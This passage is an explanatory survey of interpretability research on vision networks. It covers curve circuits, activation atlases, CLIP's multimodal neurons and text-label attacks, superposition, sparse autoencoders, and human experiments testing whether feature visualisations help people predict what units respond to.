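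*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar circuit, which includes features in mixed4b for animals facing left and animals facing right. These features are directions that a sparse autoencoder found, so the distinction between left and right does not depend on choosing single channels.

Researchers can also test a circuit by removing weights. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) starts from a set of images and keeps only the weights needed to preserve a unit's responses to them. In a unit that detects circles, the responses to arcs at different rotations depended on different weights, while the responses to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared weights. We would expect this if the unit combines several arc detectors, each of which responds to arcs of different sizes. To check that the method does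 not find separate parts everywhere, the researchers split the images for another unit into random halves, and both halves led to nearly the same weights.

Curve circuits also occur outside InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also uses sparse-autoencoder features to trace how a vision transformer detects the upper half of a curve. Line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, which combines with more line detectors into a more complex one. Because transformers have a very different design from convolutional networks, finding this circuit in one makes it more likely that building curves from lines is a general solution to image recognition.

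### A map of typical activations

Pictures of single units miss something, because an image activates many units at once. Carter and colleagues compare units to the letters of the alphabet, which tell a reader little about which words are common. Their Activation Atlas shows the combinations that actually occur:

1. They ran one million random ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of one layer at one random position per image. In a layer with 512 channels, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
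2. A program called UMAP placed the lists on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together.
3. They divided the map into a grid and averaged all the lists in each cell.
4. For each average, they computed an image that produces a similar combination of activations.

In the last step, the search needs to find an image whose activations, h, are high and in the same proportions as the average, v. The usual target for a direction is the dot product h·v, which Carter and colleagues multiply by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. If v = (1, 0), the usual target gives h = (10, 10) a score of 10 and h = (8, 0) a score of 8. Multiplying by the cosine once changes the scores to about 7.1 and 8, so the activations that point in the same direction as v now score higher.

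The resulting maps show regions of animal heads, fur, legs, water, text and people. Few ImageNet classes refer to people, but the network seems to have learned features for them because they often appear with hammers, bow ties and basketballs. The maps also support part of the ordering in the 2017 catalogue. Sand and water occupy separate areas in mixed4c, where both support the class "sandbar", but a single cell combines them in the last block, mixed5b.

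Some of what a map shows may come from the way it was made. If half the lists in a cell were (4, 0) and half were (0, 4), their average would be (2, 2), a combination that none of the images produced. Carter and colleagues warn that a poor choice of grid can hide important features in this way, and that the layout depends on UMAP's settings. They also point out that a smooth path across the map, for instance from one person to a crowd, may not be smooth in the original 512 dimensions.

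The team used the atlas to make testable predictions. They compared the activations that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark". One picture on the shark side resembled both a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. Its strongest link was to the class "baseball", which suggested that a baseball might count as evidence for a shark. When the team pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball".

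To test how reliably such patches worked, the researchers tried sets of ten on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches produced the predicted wrong class in about two of five images, or about half when the researchers also chose the best corner and size for each image. They compared these results with those from patches of random noise, to check that the patches weren't working only by covering part of the original object.

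The researchers drew these hypotheses from the atlas and tested them by pasting patches onto images. This is a good test, because few people would have guessed that adding a baseball would favour the shark classification. But the researchers chose promising comparisons, and they say that many others yield no useful patch. Noodles, for example, were less effective at making the network classify a frying pan as a wok. The experiment also does not show that the network confuses stitching with teeth, because another feature of the baseball might have caused the change. To test the stitching explanation, researchers could suppress the suspected combination of activations and paste the baseball again.

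### Units for photographs, drawings and words

CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions from the internet, developed more abstract units than InceptionV1, which learned from class labels. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe a unit in one version of CLIP that responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of Spider-Man, and to images of the word "spider". They compare it to a neuron that Quiroga and colleagues found in a human brain in 2005, which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. By contrast, a person-detecting unit in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

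Michael Petrov and Goh first noticed the Spider-Man unit in the dataset examples, not through feature visualisation, according to the paper's credits. The optimised pictures were more useful for surveying the rest of the layer, which has thousands of units. The team looked at each unit's pictures alongside the dataset examples and the English words, shown as images, that activated it most. In a sample of 50 units, they judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% to respond to several unrelated things and 6% to be unclear. They made these judgements themselves, so the figures partly depend on how readily they saw a common theme.

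The pictures occasionally contained something the researchers did not know. The optimised image for a unit linked to South Africa contained the word "Imbewu", which they looked up and found was the title of a South African television drama. Their expectations could not have produced the word, so it provided a small independent check on the unit's label.

For several units, the team also labelled hundreds of images across the range of activations, as Cammarata had done for curves. A unit linked to Ghana and nearby countries responded most strongly to images of flags, country names and the like. Its medium-strength responses, which were much more common, mostly related to the ethnicity of the people in the image. A picture optimised for the highest activation would tend to show the flags and names but not the response to ethnicity, which matters more for judging whether the model is biased.

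### The labelled apple

If units in CLIP respond to an object's written name as well as to the object itself, a misleading label should change how CLIP classifies the object. The team tested this by attaching handwritten notes to ordinary objects. When the note on an apple read "iPod", CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that it was more confident in this answer than it had been without the note. CLIP had to choose one class for an image that contained both an apple and the word "iPod", so the result shows that text can outweigh an object, but it is weaker evidence about whether CLIP detected the apple.

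The researchers then added a word in eight places on 1,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the effect. They found suitable words either by looking for units that respond to particular text or by trying short class names.

| Added text | Intended wrong class | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | From a unit | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | From the class names | 62.2% |
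| meow | Siamese cat | From a unit | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | From a unit | 36.4% |

The dollar signs are the most direct test of a unit's interpretation, because they do not spell the class name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a finance unit that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and someone who knew this could predict that adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog would make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The apple labelled "iPod" tests the broader hypothesis that CLIP treats written words as evidence of the things they name, because the label was taken from the class names.

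These experiments changed the image by adding text, which affects many units at once. Showing that a particular unit is responsible requires changing that unit directly. Goh and colleagues did this for some units linked to emotions. They gave CLIP a blank image, artificially raised each unit's activation, and confirmed that the match with the corresponding emotion word improved. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) used a similar intervention in a language model connected to a vision model, and found that changing such neurons could remove concepts from image captions.

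A survey of units can still miss much of what a network has learned. The OpenAI team noticed that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco unit. They also failed to break the concept down into simpler units such as "California" and "city". They suspect that CLIP stores it as a direction in its activations or in some more complex form, which a catalogue with one picture per unit would not show.

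## What if one unit responds to several unrelated things?

A catalogue with one picture per unit can also mislead about the units it does cover. Suppose a unit reaches an activation of 10 for cat faces and 9 for cars. A perfect search for the highest activation would always return a cat. Gradient ascent could stop at a car if it started near one, but searches that start from noise tend to end in similar images. A researcher who repeats the search will probably get more cats and label the unit a cat detector.

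When one unit responds to several kinds of input that look different, researchers call these kinds the unit's facets. They are often more closely related than, say, cats and cars. The output unit for "bell pepper" has to respond to red and green peppers, whole or cut open. Optimising an image for all of these at once may produce a mixture of colours and fragments that resembles none of them.

### Starting from different photographs

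One remedy is to start the search in several places on purpose. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, did this for CaffeNet, the variant of AlexNet that they later visualised with a generator. For a class output, their method has five steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
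2. Compress each list of activations to a point on a flat map, so that similar photographs lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. In each cluster, average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest the centre.
5. Start a search for the class from each of these blurred averages, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels and small random shifts.

For "movie theater", the method produced separate pictures of the rows of seats inside and the building from outside. For "grocery store", it produced shelves of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. For units inside the network, the method used the 1,000 images or patches that activated each one most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, and the differences between facets grew from the third layer on.

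A facet's absence from the optimised images is weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it. When Nguyen and colleagues started a search from a photograph of a stuffed pepper, it produced a whole pepper. The network might never have linked the stuffing to the class, but whole peppers might also be so common in the training images that most searches lead to them. The starting image can also determine what the search adds. A search for the class "reel" that started from a photograph with a fish in it added more fish instead of fishing reels.

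The number of facets is the researcher's choice too. Ten clusters give ten pictures, whether the unit has three facets or thirty.

### Rewarding differences

The other remedy needs no photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes optimising several pictures for the same unit together, with an extra term in the target that rewards them for being different. The authors took the measure of resemblance from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of another picture. For each picture, the program computes a table G with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

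Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p), summed over all positions p,

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. The entry is large if the two channels are active in the same places. Moving a cat from the left of the picture to the right hardly changes the table, because the sum runs over all positions. Two pictures therefore count as different only if they activate different combinations of channels.

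Write g₁, g₂ and so on for the tables of the different pictures, each laid out as one long list of numbers. The diversity term is

C = − Σ (gₐ · g_b) / (‖gₐ‖ ‖g_b‖), summed over all a and b with a ≠ b.

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists. It is 1 if the pictures activate the same combinations in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no combination in common. The program maximises the activations plus λC, where λ is the weight of the diversity term.

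For the unit that responds to cats at 10 and cars at 9, two nearly identical cats score 10 + 10 − 2λ, because the sum counts each pair twice. A cat and a car with nothing in common score 10 + 9 = 19, so the search scores higher with one of each when λ is above 0.5.

If the diversity term's weight, λ, is too large, the pictures can include things that barely activate the unit. Suppose grass activates it at 2. A cat and a patch of grass then have a total activation of only 12, but they beat two cats once λ exceeds 4. It therefore helps to check how strongly each picture activates the unit. *Feature Visualization* also warns that the diversity term can produce unrelated details, such as eyes, and make pictures differ in unnatural ways.

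### Fur, balls and cars

The diversity term changed the label of channel 143 in mixed4a from the top of a dog's head to fur. Because the term can itself add eyes, the pictures without eyes are the better evidence.

The diverse pictures for channel 9 in mixed5a show several kinds of ball, so a label such as "tennis ball" would be too narrow. However, the method did not separate the kinds cleanly. A researcher who wanted one picture of a football and another of a golf ball would do better with clusters of photographs.

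The diverse optimised images for channel 55 in mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars, and so do the photographs that activate it. No obvious label covers all three. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

It is hard to be sure that the things are unrelated. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, considers whether a unit that responds to cats and cars might detect sleekness. It should then also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to the explainer, researchers have tried this with similar units and found that they responded only to cats and cars. But each such test rules out only one shared property. The unit might instead detect pairs of bright round things, such as a cat's eyes and a car's headlights, and ruling that out would take photographs of cars from the side.

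Nguyen and colleagues encountered the same difficulty in 2016. The optimised image for one unit in a late layer of CaffeNet looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that activated the unit most also included whales and sharks, so "something underwater" might be a better description than a list of animals and equipment. They also tried two methods that trace a unit's activation back to parts of the image, but could not settle whether such units really respond to unrelated things.

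### Why mixed units matter

Polysemantic units make circuits harder to trace. If channel 55 has a positive weight to a later unit, its cat response may help that unit detect animals, or its car response may help it detect vehicles. The weight doesn't show which response matters to the later unit, and neither does a longer label such as "cats, foxes and cars". Liv Gorton writes in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* that researchers recognised this as a major limitation of the original work on circuits.

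*Feature Visualization* concluded that neurons may be the wrong thing to visualise. The alternative is a direction, a combination of all the neurons in a layer, which the search can maximise as it would a single neuron. In one example, adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic.

### Neurons or directions?

A layer has infinitely many directions, and its neurons are only a few of them. In the paper that introduced adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether neurons are special by picking random directions and looking at the real images that activated each one most. On handwritten digits, one random direction favoured digits with a loop at the lower left, and another favoured a rounded upper right. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single neuron. The researchers found the same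 with AlexNet on photographs, and concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

This was a judgement by eye, based on a few images per direction, and people readily see a theme in a row of similar pictures. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the judgement with a measurement. It used images labelled with 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, it compared the regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5% with the regions labelled with each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover. If the unit's region covers 100 pixels, the labelled region covers 150 and they share 40, the score is 40/210, or about 0.19.

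In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted a unit as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share only 8 pixels. For the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. People labelled one unit "windows" and the program labelled it "chequered", so the two can disagree without either being wrong.

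To compare neurons with random directions, Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer at random. A case with two neurons shows what a rotation does. Suppose one has activation d for dogs and the other has activation c for cars. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units,

(d + c)/√2 and (c − d)/√2.

After the rotation, the first axis responds to both dogs and cars, and the second distinguishes between them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it. If random directions were as easy to interpret as neurons, the rotated layer should have matched about as many concepts as the original. It matched 80% fewer, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

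*Feature Visualization* helps reconcile the two results by reporting that random directions often seem meaningful, but less often than neurons. The count is better evidence than a judgement by eye. It misses concepts outside its vocabulary, but this limitation affects both neurons and rotated units. The experiment shows only that neurons are better than an arbitrary choice of axes, so some carefully chosen directions might be better still.

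In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why individual neurons might be meaningful in only some layers. A convolutional layer sets each neuron's negative values to zero separately. This treats the directions that correspond to single neurons differently from all others, and may encourage features to line up with them. Other parts of a network, such as the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, have no such step, so a single number there is no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction.

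Directions may not fully solve this problem either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) accepts that polysemantic neurons are a main reason to prefer directions, but points out that scaling a layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off. The rest of the network may therefore treat the same direction differently at different scales.

### Choosing a direction with labelled photographs

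If random directions are poor, researchers can try to train better ones. To get a direction for "horse", they collect photographs with and without horses and train a linear classifier to separate them by the activations they produce in one layer. The classifier's weights form the direction.

*Probing the Probes* examined in 2025 what such directions detect, using 148 concepts in ResNet-50. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier for each concept, then trained a second one to detect photographs that the first had wrongly accepted. The second classifier for "horse", for example, learned from pictures mistaken for horses. These second classifiers should have been useless, but on average they recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing.

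The two directions for a concept were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Much of what a trained direction detects may therefore be things that appear with the concept, such as a fence near a horse. This is easy to overlook when the label is supplied in advance, and the paper uses feature visualisation to find out what the directions respond to.

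Labelled photographs also limit the search to concepts that somebody has thought of. To find a network's own features, researchers needed a theory of how a layer stores them.

### Superposition

The main candidate is superposition, in which features outnumber neurons and so have to overlap. The simplest case has two features that share one number, h. The network computes h = x₁ − x₂ and reads the features back as

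y₁ = max(0, h) and y₂ = max(0, −h).

If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, h is 1 and the outputs are correctly 1 and 0. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the outputs are correctly 0 and 1. If both are present, they cancel and the network loses both.

Sharing loses fewer features than storing only one if the features are rare enough. If each appears independently in 10% of inputs, both appear together in 1%. The network loses both in those cases, so it loses two features per 100 inputs. If h stored only the first feature, the network would lose the second ten times per 100 inputs. With features that each appear in 80% of inputs, sharing loses 128 features per 100 inputs and storing only one loses 80.

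Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze five features of different importance into two numbers and restore them:

h = Wx, y = max(0, Wᵀh + b),

where x lists the strengths of the features, W holds one direction per feature, and b is a constant that can cancel small errors. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that worked like the example above. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged like the points of a pentagon.

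The pentagon shows how polysemantic neurons can arise. Its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one direction lies along the first neuron, its two neighbours also activate that neuron at about 0.31 times their strength, since cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The neuron therefore responds to three features, which may be unrelated. Features that share a neuron interfere least when they rarely occur together, so cat faces and cars could share one with little interference.

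Overlaps can be much smaller in a real layer. A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In a layer with 512 channels, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the rotation example, two neurons had enough room for two features, but one of the new units still responded to both dogs and cars. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over from their small networks to real ones.

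*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the toy model to study when features overlap, and distinguishes three cases by the effective number of features a network represents. Suppose there are 100 features and a layer has 20 neurons. A network that represents 20 features or fewer can keep them all at right angles. One that represents 60 has to let them overlap and still leaves out the other 40. One that represents all 100 also has to let them overlap.

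*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, reports that training networks without superposition has proved difficult and may be impractical until far more computing power is available. Researchers have mostly tried to separate the features after training instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a layer's activations with a few directions from a large dictionary. With x for the list of activations at one position, the description has the form

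x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, fᵢ(x) says how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Nobody tells the SAE which features to look for. It learns the directions by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x),

where x̂ is its reconstruction of x. The first part penalises inaccurate descriptions, and the second penalises descriptions that use many features.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the first responds to both cats and cars. A cat produces the activations (4, 3, 0) and a car produces (4, 0, 3), so the two are indistinguishable from the first neuron alone. If the dictionary contains the directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), the SAE can describe the cat as 5 times the first direction and the car as 5 times the second. Using the neurons as the dictionary would also work, but the feature strengths for the cat would then add up to 4 + 3 =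 7 instead of 5. The penalty therefore favours the separate cat and car directions.

The dictionary also makes circuits easier to read. Olah and colleagues had defined circuits so that they could connect directions as well as neurons. The weight from a direction to a later unit is the sum of the neurons' weights, each multiplied by the neuron's share in the direction. If the later unit gives the three neurons weights of 1, 2 and −3, the weight from the cat direction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2, and the weight from the car direction is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1. Cats therefore excite the later unit and cars inhibit it, which is not clear from the first neuron's weight of 1 alone.

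The SAE finds directions but doesn't label them, so someone still has to work out what each one responds to. It also finds only compact descriptions, which may not be the ones the rest of the network uses.

*PURE* (2024) splits a polysemantic neuron according to the circuits that feed it. If eye and fur units cause its response to some images and wheel units cause its response to others, the method treats the two responses as separate features. *PURE* reports that this separates features better than grouping images by their activations.

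### The missing curve detectors

Researchers developed SAEs mainly on language models. In 2024, Gorton applied them to the five earliest layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, using dictionaries two to eight times as large as the part of the layer they described. She then interpreted the features with optimised pictures and dataset examples. To avoid judging a feature only by its strongest responses, she sampled photographs from ten equal intervals between zero and its highest activation.

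She also found that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 for newer software had a slight difference from the original that significantly changed its behaviour. Pictures made with such a copy may not match those in the 2017 catalogue, even if the search is identical.

The ten known curve units left some orientations uncovered. Gorton tested her features with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues used. Some features matched the known units, and others responded to curves in the gaps. This suggests that the network represents those orientations across several neurons, so a catalogue of individual neurons could not show them. If the curve units sample one continuous range of orientations, as Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue, a larger dictionary might contain more detectors within that range, and their number would depend partly on the dictionary's size.

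Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, which suggested superposition. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on using many features. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger.

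This supports her suspicion. If the two curves usually appeared together, a single feature for both would incur a smaller penalty than two separate ones, so a stronger penalty should have preserved it. But the result concerns one neuron, and Gorton calls her paper a "very early report" that presents examples and does not defend a general trend.

### Visualising SAE features

The later layers of InceptionV1 contain many polysemantic neurons. For *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Matthew Bozoukov trained SAEs on layers mixed4a to mixed4e in 2025. His SAEs keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the others to zero, instead of penalising the use of many features. Each SAE has 16 times as many features as its layer has channels, so the SAE for mixed4a, which has 512 channels, has about 8,000 features.

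These layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Bozoukov found that animal features were concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch in most of the layers, and that many colour features in mixed4d relied on the 1 × 1 branch. Better units do not guarantee readable pictures, however. The optimised pictures of his features were often so abstract that he needed photographs to interpret them, although the pictures and photographs usually agreed.

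Current work on vision models often uses dataset examples to show SAE features. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, from 2026, cites two 2025 methods that retrieve photographs with high activations, and warns that the choice of cutoff can distort the results. Suppose 900 photographs activate a feature at 5 to 6, and 100 activate it more strongly. A random sample of photographs above 5 will show mostly weak activations, while raising the cutoff to 6 removes 90% of the candidates. The feature may then seem to change meaning, although only the cutoff has changed. Sampling from evenly spaced activation intervals, as Gorton did, reduces this problem.

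*SALVE* combines an optimised picture with a test of what the feature does. Vegard Flovik trained an SAE on the last layer before the class outputs of ResNet-18, after adapting the network to ten ImageNet classes. Activation maximisation for one feature, starting from noise, produced round shapes and then the dimpled surface of a golf ball. He then changed the network's final weights according to

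w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|),

where c is the feature's share in the activation that the weight applies to, and α sets the strength of the edit. If c is 0.5, an α of 1 halves the weight and an α of 2 removes it.

Suppressing the main feature for "church" reduced the network's accuracy on churches almost to zero, with little effect on other classes. In a photograph of both a church and a golf ball, the same edit changed the network's answer from "church" to "golf ball". This is strong evidence that the feature matters to the class, but it was an easy case to test. With only ten classes and an SAE directly before the class outputs, one feature dominated each class, so suppressing that feature nearly removed the class.

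A feature for towers was a harder test, because both churches and old petrol pumps activated it. Suppressing it lowered the network's accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, presumably because the network can also recognise a church by other features. Looking only at photographs of towers would not have revealed this difference.

### What language-model research kept and replaced

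Research on language models adopted much of this work's vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues present curve detectors in vision networks and directions in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, as examples of the same idea. In a well-known case from language, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also report that neurons with a clear meaning seem rare in large language models. Researchers therefore needed directions even more there than in InceptionV1, and they now trace circuits between SAE features instead of neurons.

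Researchers also still catalogue features, but there are now far more of them. Bozoukov mentions an SAE for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which only about 12 million were ever active. At ten seconds each, a person could look through InceptionV1's roughly 5,000 channels in 14 hours, but 12 million features would take nearly four years without a break. He recommends automated interpretation as the next step even for InceptionV1, and cites work in which language models write the descriptions of neurons.

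Optimised inputs play a smaller part in interpreting language models. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but if it moves a word slightly towards another word, the text is no longer readable. Researchers have still tried to optimise prompts. They have less reason to do so than with images, because a list of passages that activate a feature is often easier to describe in words than a set of photographs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* also points out that images lack the ready-made separate elements that text has, which makes it harder to tie a unit in an image model to a concept.

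The other substitute is intervention. According to *SALVE*, most recent work that uses SAE features to control models relies on steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. If adding a direction makes a language model write about bridges, the direction evidently affects its output.

However, steering shows how a feature affects the output, while an optimised input shows what activates the feature. Suppose all the passages that most activate a feature are contracts. The feature might respond to agreements between people or merely to legal language, and steering could produce a contract in either case. To find out which, a researcher could check whether the feature activates on an agreement written in casual language or on a legal text about something else.

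## Do the pictures help people predict what a unit responds to?

Someone who knows what activates a unit should be able to predict its response to a new image. Researchers chose most of the labels for InceptionV1's channels, such as "fur" or "balls", by looking at optimised pictures and judging for themselves what these had in common. From 2020 on, a group based mainly in Tübingen tested whether such pictures help people predict responses correctly.

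### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues designed the basic test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). ("CNN" stands for convolutional neural network.) A participant sees two new photographs, one that activates a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and picks the one they think activates it strongly. Reference images at the sides of the screen help with the choice. In the standard version, nine show what activates the channel most and nine show what activates it least. A participant who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time on average.

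The reference images were either optimised pictures made with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet, which the researchers had intended only as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, ten participants were right in 82% of trials with the optimised pictures and in 92% with the photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with the photographs than with the optimised pictures, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster.

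The optimised pictures therefore helped, but photographs helped more. Both scores are probably near the upper limit of what people can achieve, because the two test photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range and participants learned after every trial whether they were right.

A second experiment with 23 participants varied the number of reference images. Given one strongly activating image, participants were right in about 65% of trials with an optimised picture and 73% with a photograph. With the full set of 18, the figures were 72% and 91%. The team later repeated the comparison online with 260 people, who scored 65% with optimised pictures and 84% with photographs. Across the three experiments with full sets, the benefit of photographs was fairly stable, while the benefit of optimised pictures varied a good deal.

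The second experiment also compared lay people with participants who were familiar with convolutional networks or feature visualisation. The experts did not do significantly better, so experience in reading optimised pictures may matter less than expected.

Critics had suspected that published pictures look convincing because researchers choose the best ones. Borowski and colleagues therefore compared randomly chosen channels with channels selected for their clear pictures, mostly from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. Participants did slightly better on the selected channels, but the difference could have been due to chance. Borowski and colleagues concluded that selection is a minor problem, but with only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

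### Covering part of a photograph

The first test does not address the main claim for optimised pictures, that they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Suppose the channel whose top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball responds only to the ball. A participant who thinks it responds to dogs will still choose the right photograph if that photograph also shows a dog with a ball.

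Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which this mistake could affect people's answers. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. They placed the square where it gave the lowest activation in one copy and the highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For example, if the channel responds to the ball in a photograph of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's ears should lower the activation only slightly.

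Five groups of 50 people took part online. One group saw no reference images, and the other four each saw nine that strongly activated the channel. No group saw weakly activating images.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised pictures | 68% |
| Photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four optimised pictures | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important area | 66–67% |

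People without reference images beat chance because they could guess which parts of a photograph usually matter. They would have been right about 63% of the time either by always choosing the copy where the square covered less of the main object, or by always choosing the copy where it covered the area with less variation in colour and brightness.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a paper on interpretability and AI safety, measures an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The optimised pictures raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the other aids raised it by 6 or 7. If participants either learn the answer from the pictures or make guesses that are right 60% of the time, a score of 68% means that the pictures gave them the answer in only one trial in five, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

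The differences between the four kinds of reference images were not statistically significant. Lack of effort probably does not explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test knowing exactly how it worked and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

The study therefore provides no evidence that optimised pictures give people better causal insight than photographs do, but it does not rule out an advantage, because the test was rather coarse. Each square was 90 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, so it could hide both the ball and the dog's mouth. People also tended to do worse in trials where the two squares had similar effects on the activation. The experiment covered 18 channels of one network, and for most of them accuracy was near or just above chance.

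### Nine networks and harder photographs

InceptionV1 is an old network, and its units might be unusually easy or hard to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task with two whole photographs for 767 units from nine networks, including some much larger than InceptionV1 and some trained on 400 million images. More than 1,900 people took part.

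With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time, and no newer network did better than InceptionV1. Participants also did better with photographs than with optimised pictures in every network for which the researchers tested both. The researchers left out optimised pictures for the two vision transformers because the available method added a lot of noise to the image and in effect searched at random.

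The poor results may have arisen because researchers had tuned the 2017 method on InceptionV1, so Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted it for each unit. They looked for the largest weight on the diversity term at which the pictures still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. Weak activation had affected the older methods in the tests that accompany VITAL, but it cannot explain why photographs worked better here.

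Optimised pictures helped people significantly more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one, though still far less than photographs did. This supports the view that adversarial training makes the pictures easier to use as well as better looking.

The researchers then made the task harder for ResNet-50 and a CLIP network of the same type by keeping the reference images but choosing less extreme test photographs. At the first level of difficulty, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. This is still a strong response, since only about 12,000 photographs in a collection of 1.2 million would activate the unit more strongly. Yet accuracy fell close to chance with optimised reference images, and it also fell sharply with reference photographs.

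This could be unfair if moderate responses come from different things than the strongest ones, since the reference images show only the extremes. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the units' activations form a smooth distribution with a single peak, so the test photographs should activate the unit for similar reasons. This is not conclusive, because activations from two kinds of image can overlap and look like one smooth distribution. For example, most of what moderately activates CLIP's unit for Ghana is different from what activates it most strongly.

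If moderate responses do have different causes from extreme ones, the pictures may still accurately show what causes the extreme ones. But most of a unit's responses to ordinary photographs are moderate, and this experiment suggests that optimised pictures are of little help in predicting those.

### A program that takes the test

Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering all of InceptionV1's units, of which they counted about 7,000, would cost around 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. It uses DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity fitted to human judgements. For each test photograph q, the program computes

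Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋),

where s is the average similarity between q and a set of reference images, E₊ is the set that strongly activates the unit, and E₋ is the set that weakly activates it. The program favours the photograph with the higher Δ. Suppose photograph A has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while photograph B has 0.4 and 0.5. Then Δ is 0.3 for A and −0.1 for B, so the program prefers A. The difference between the two values also determines how confident it is. A unit's score is the average probability that the program gives to the right answer over 20 pairs of photographs.

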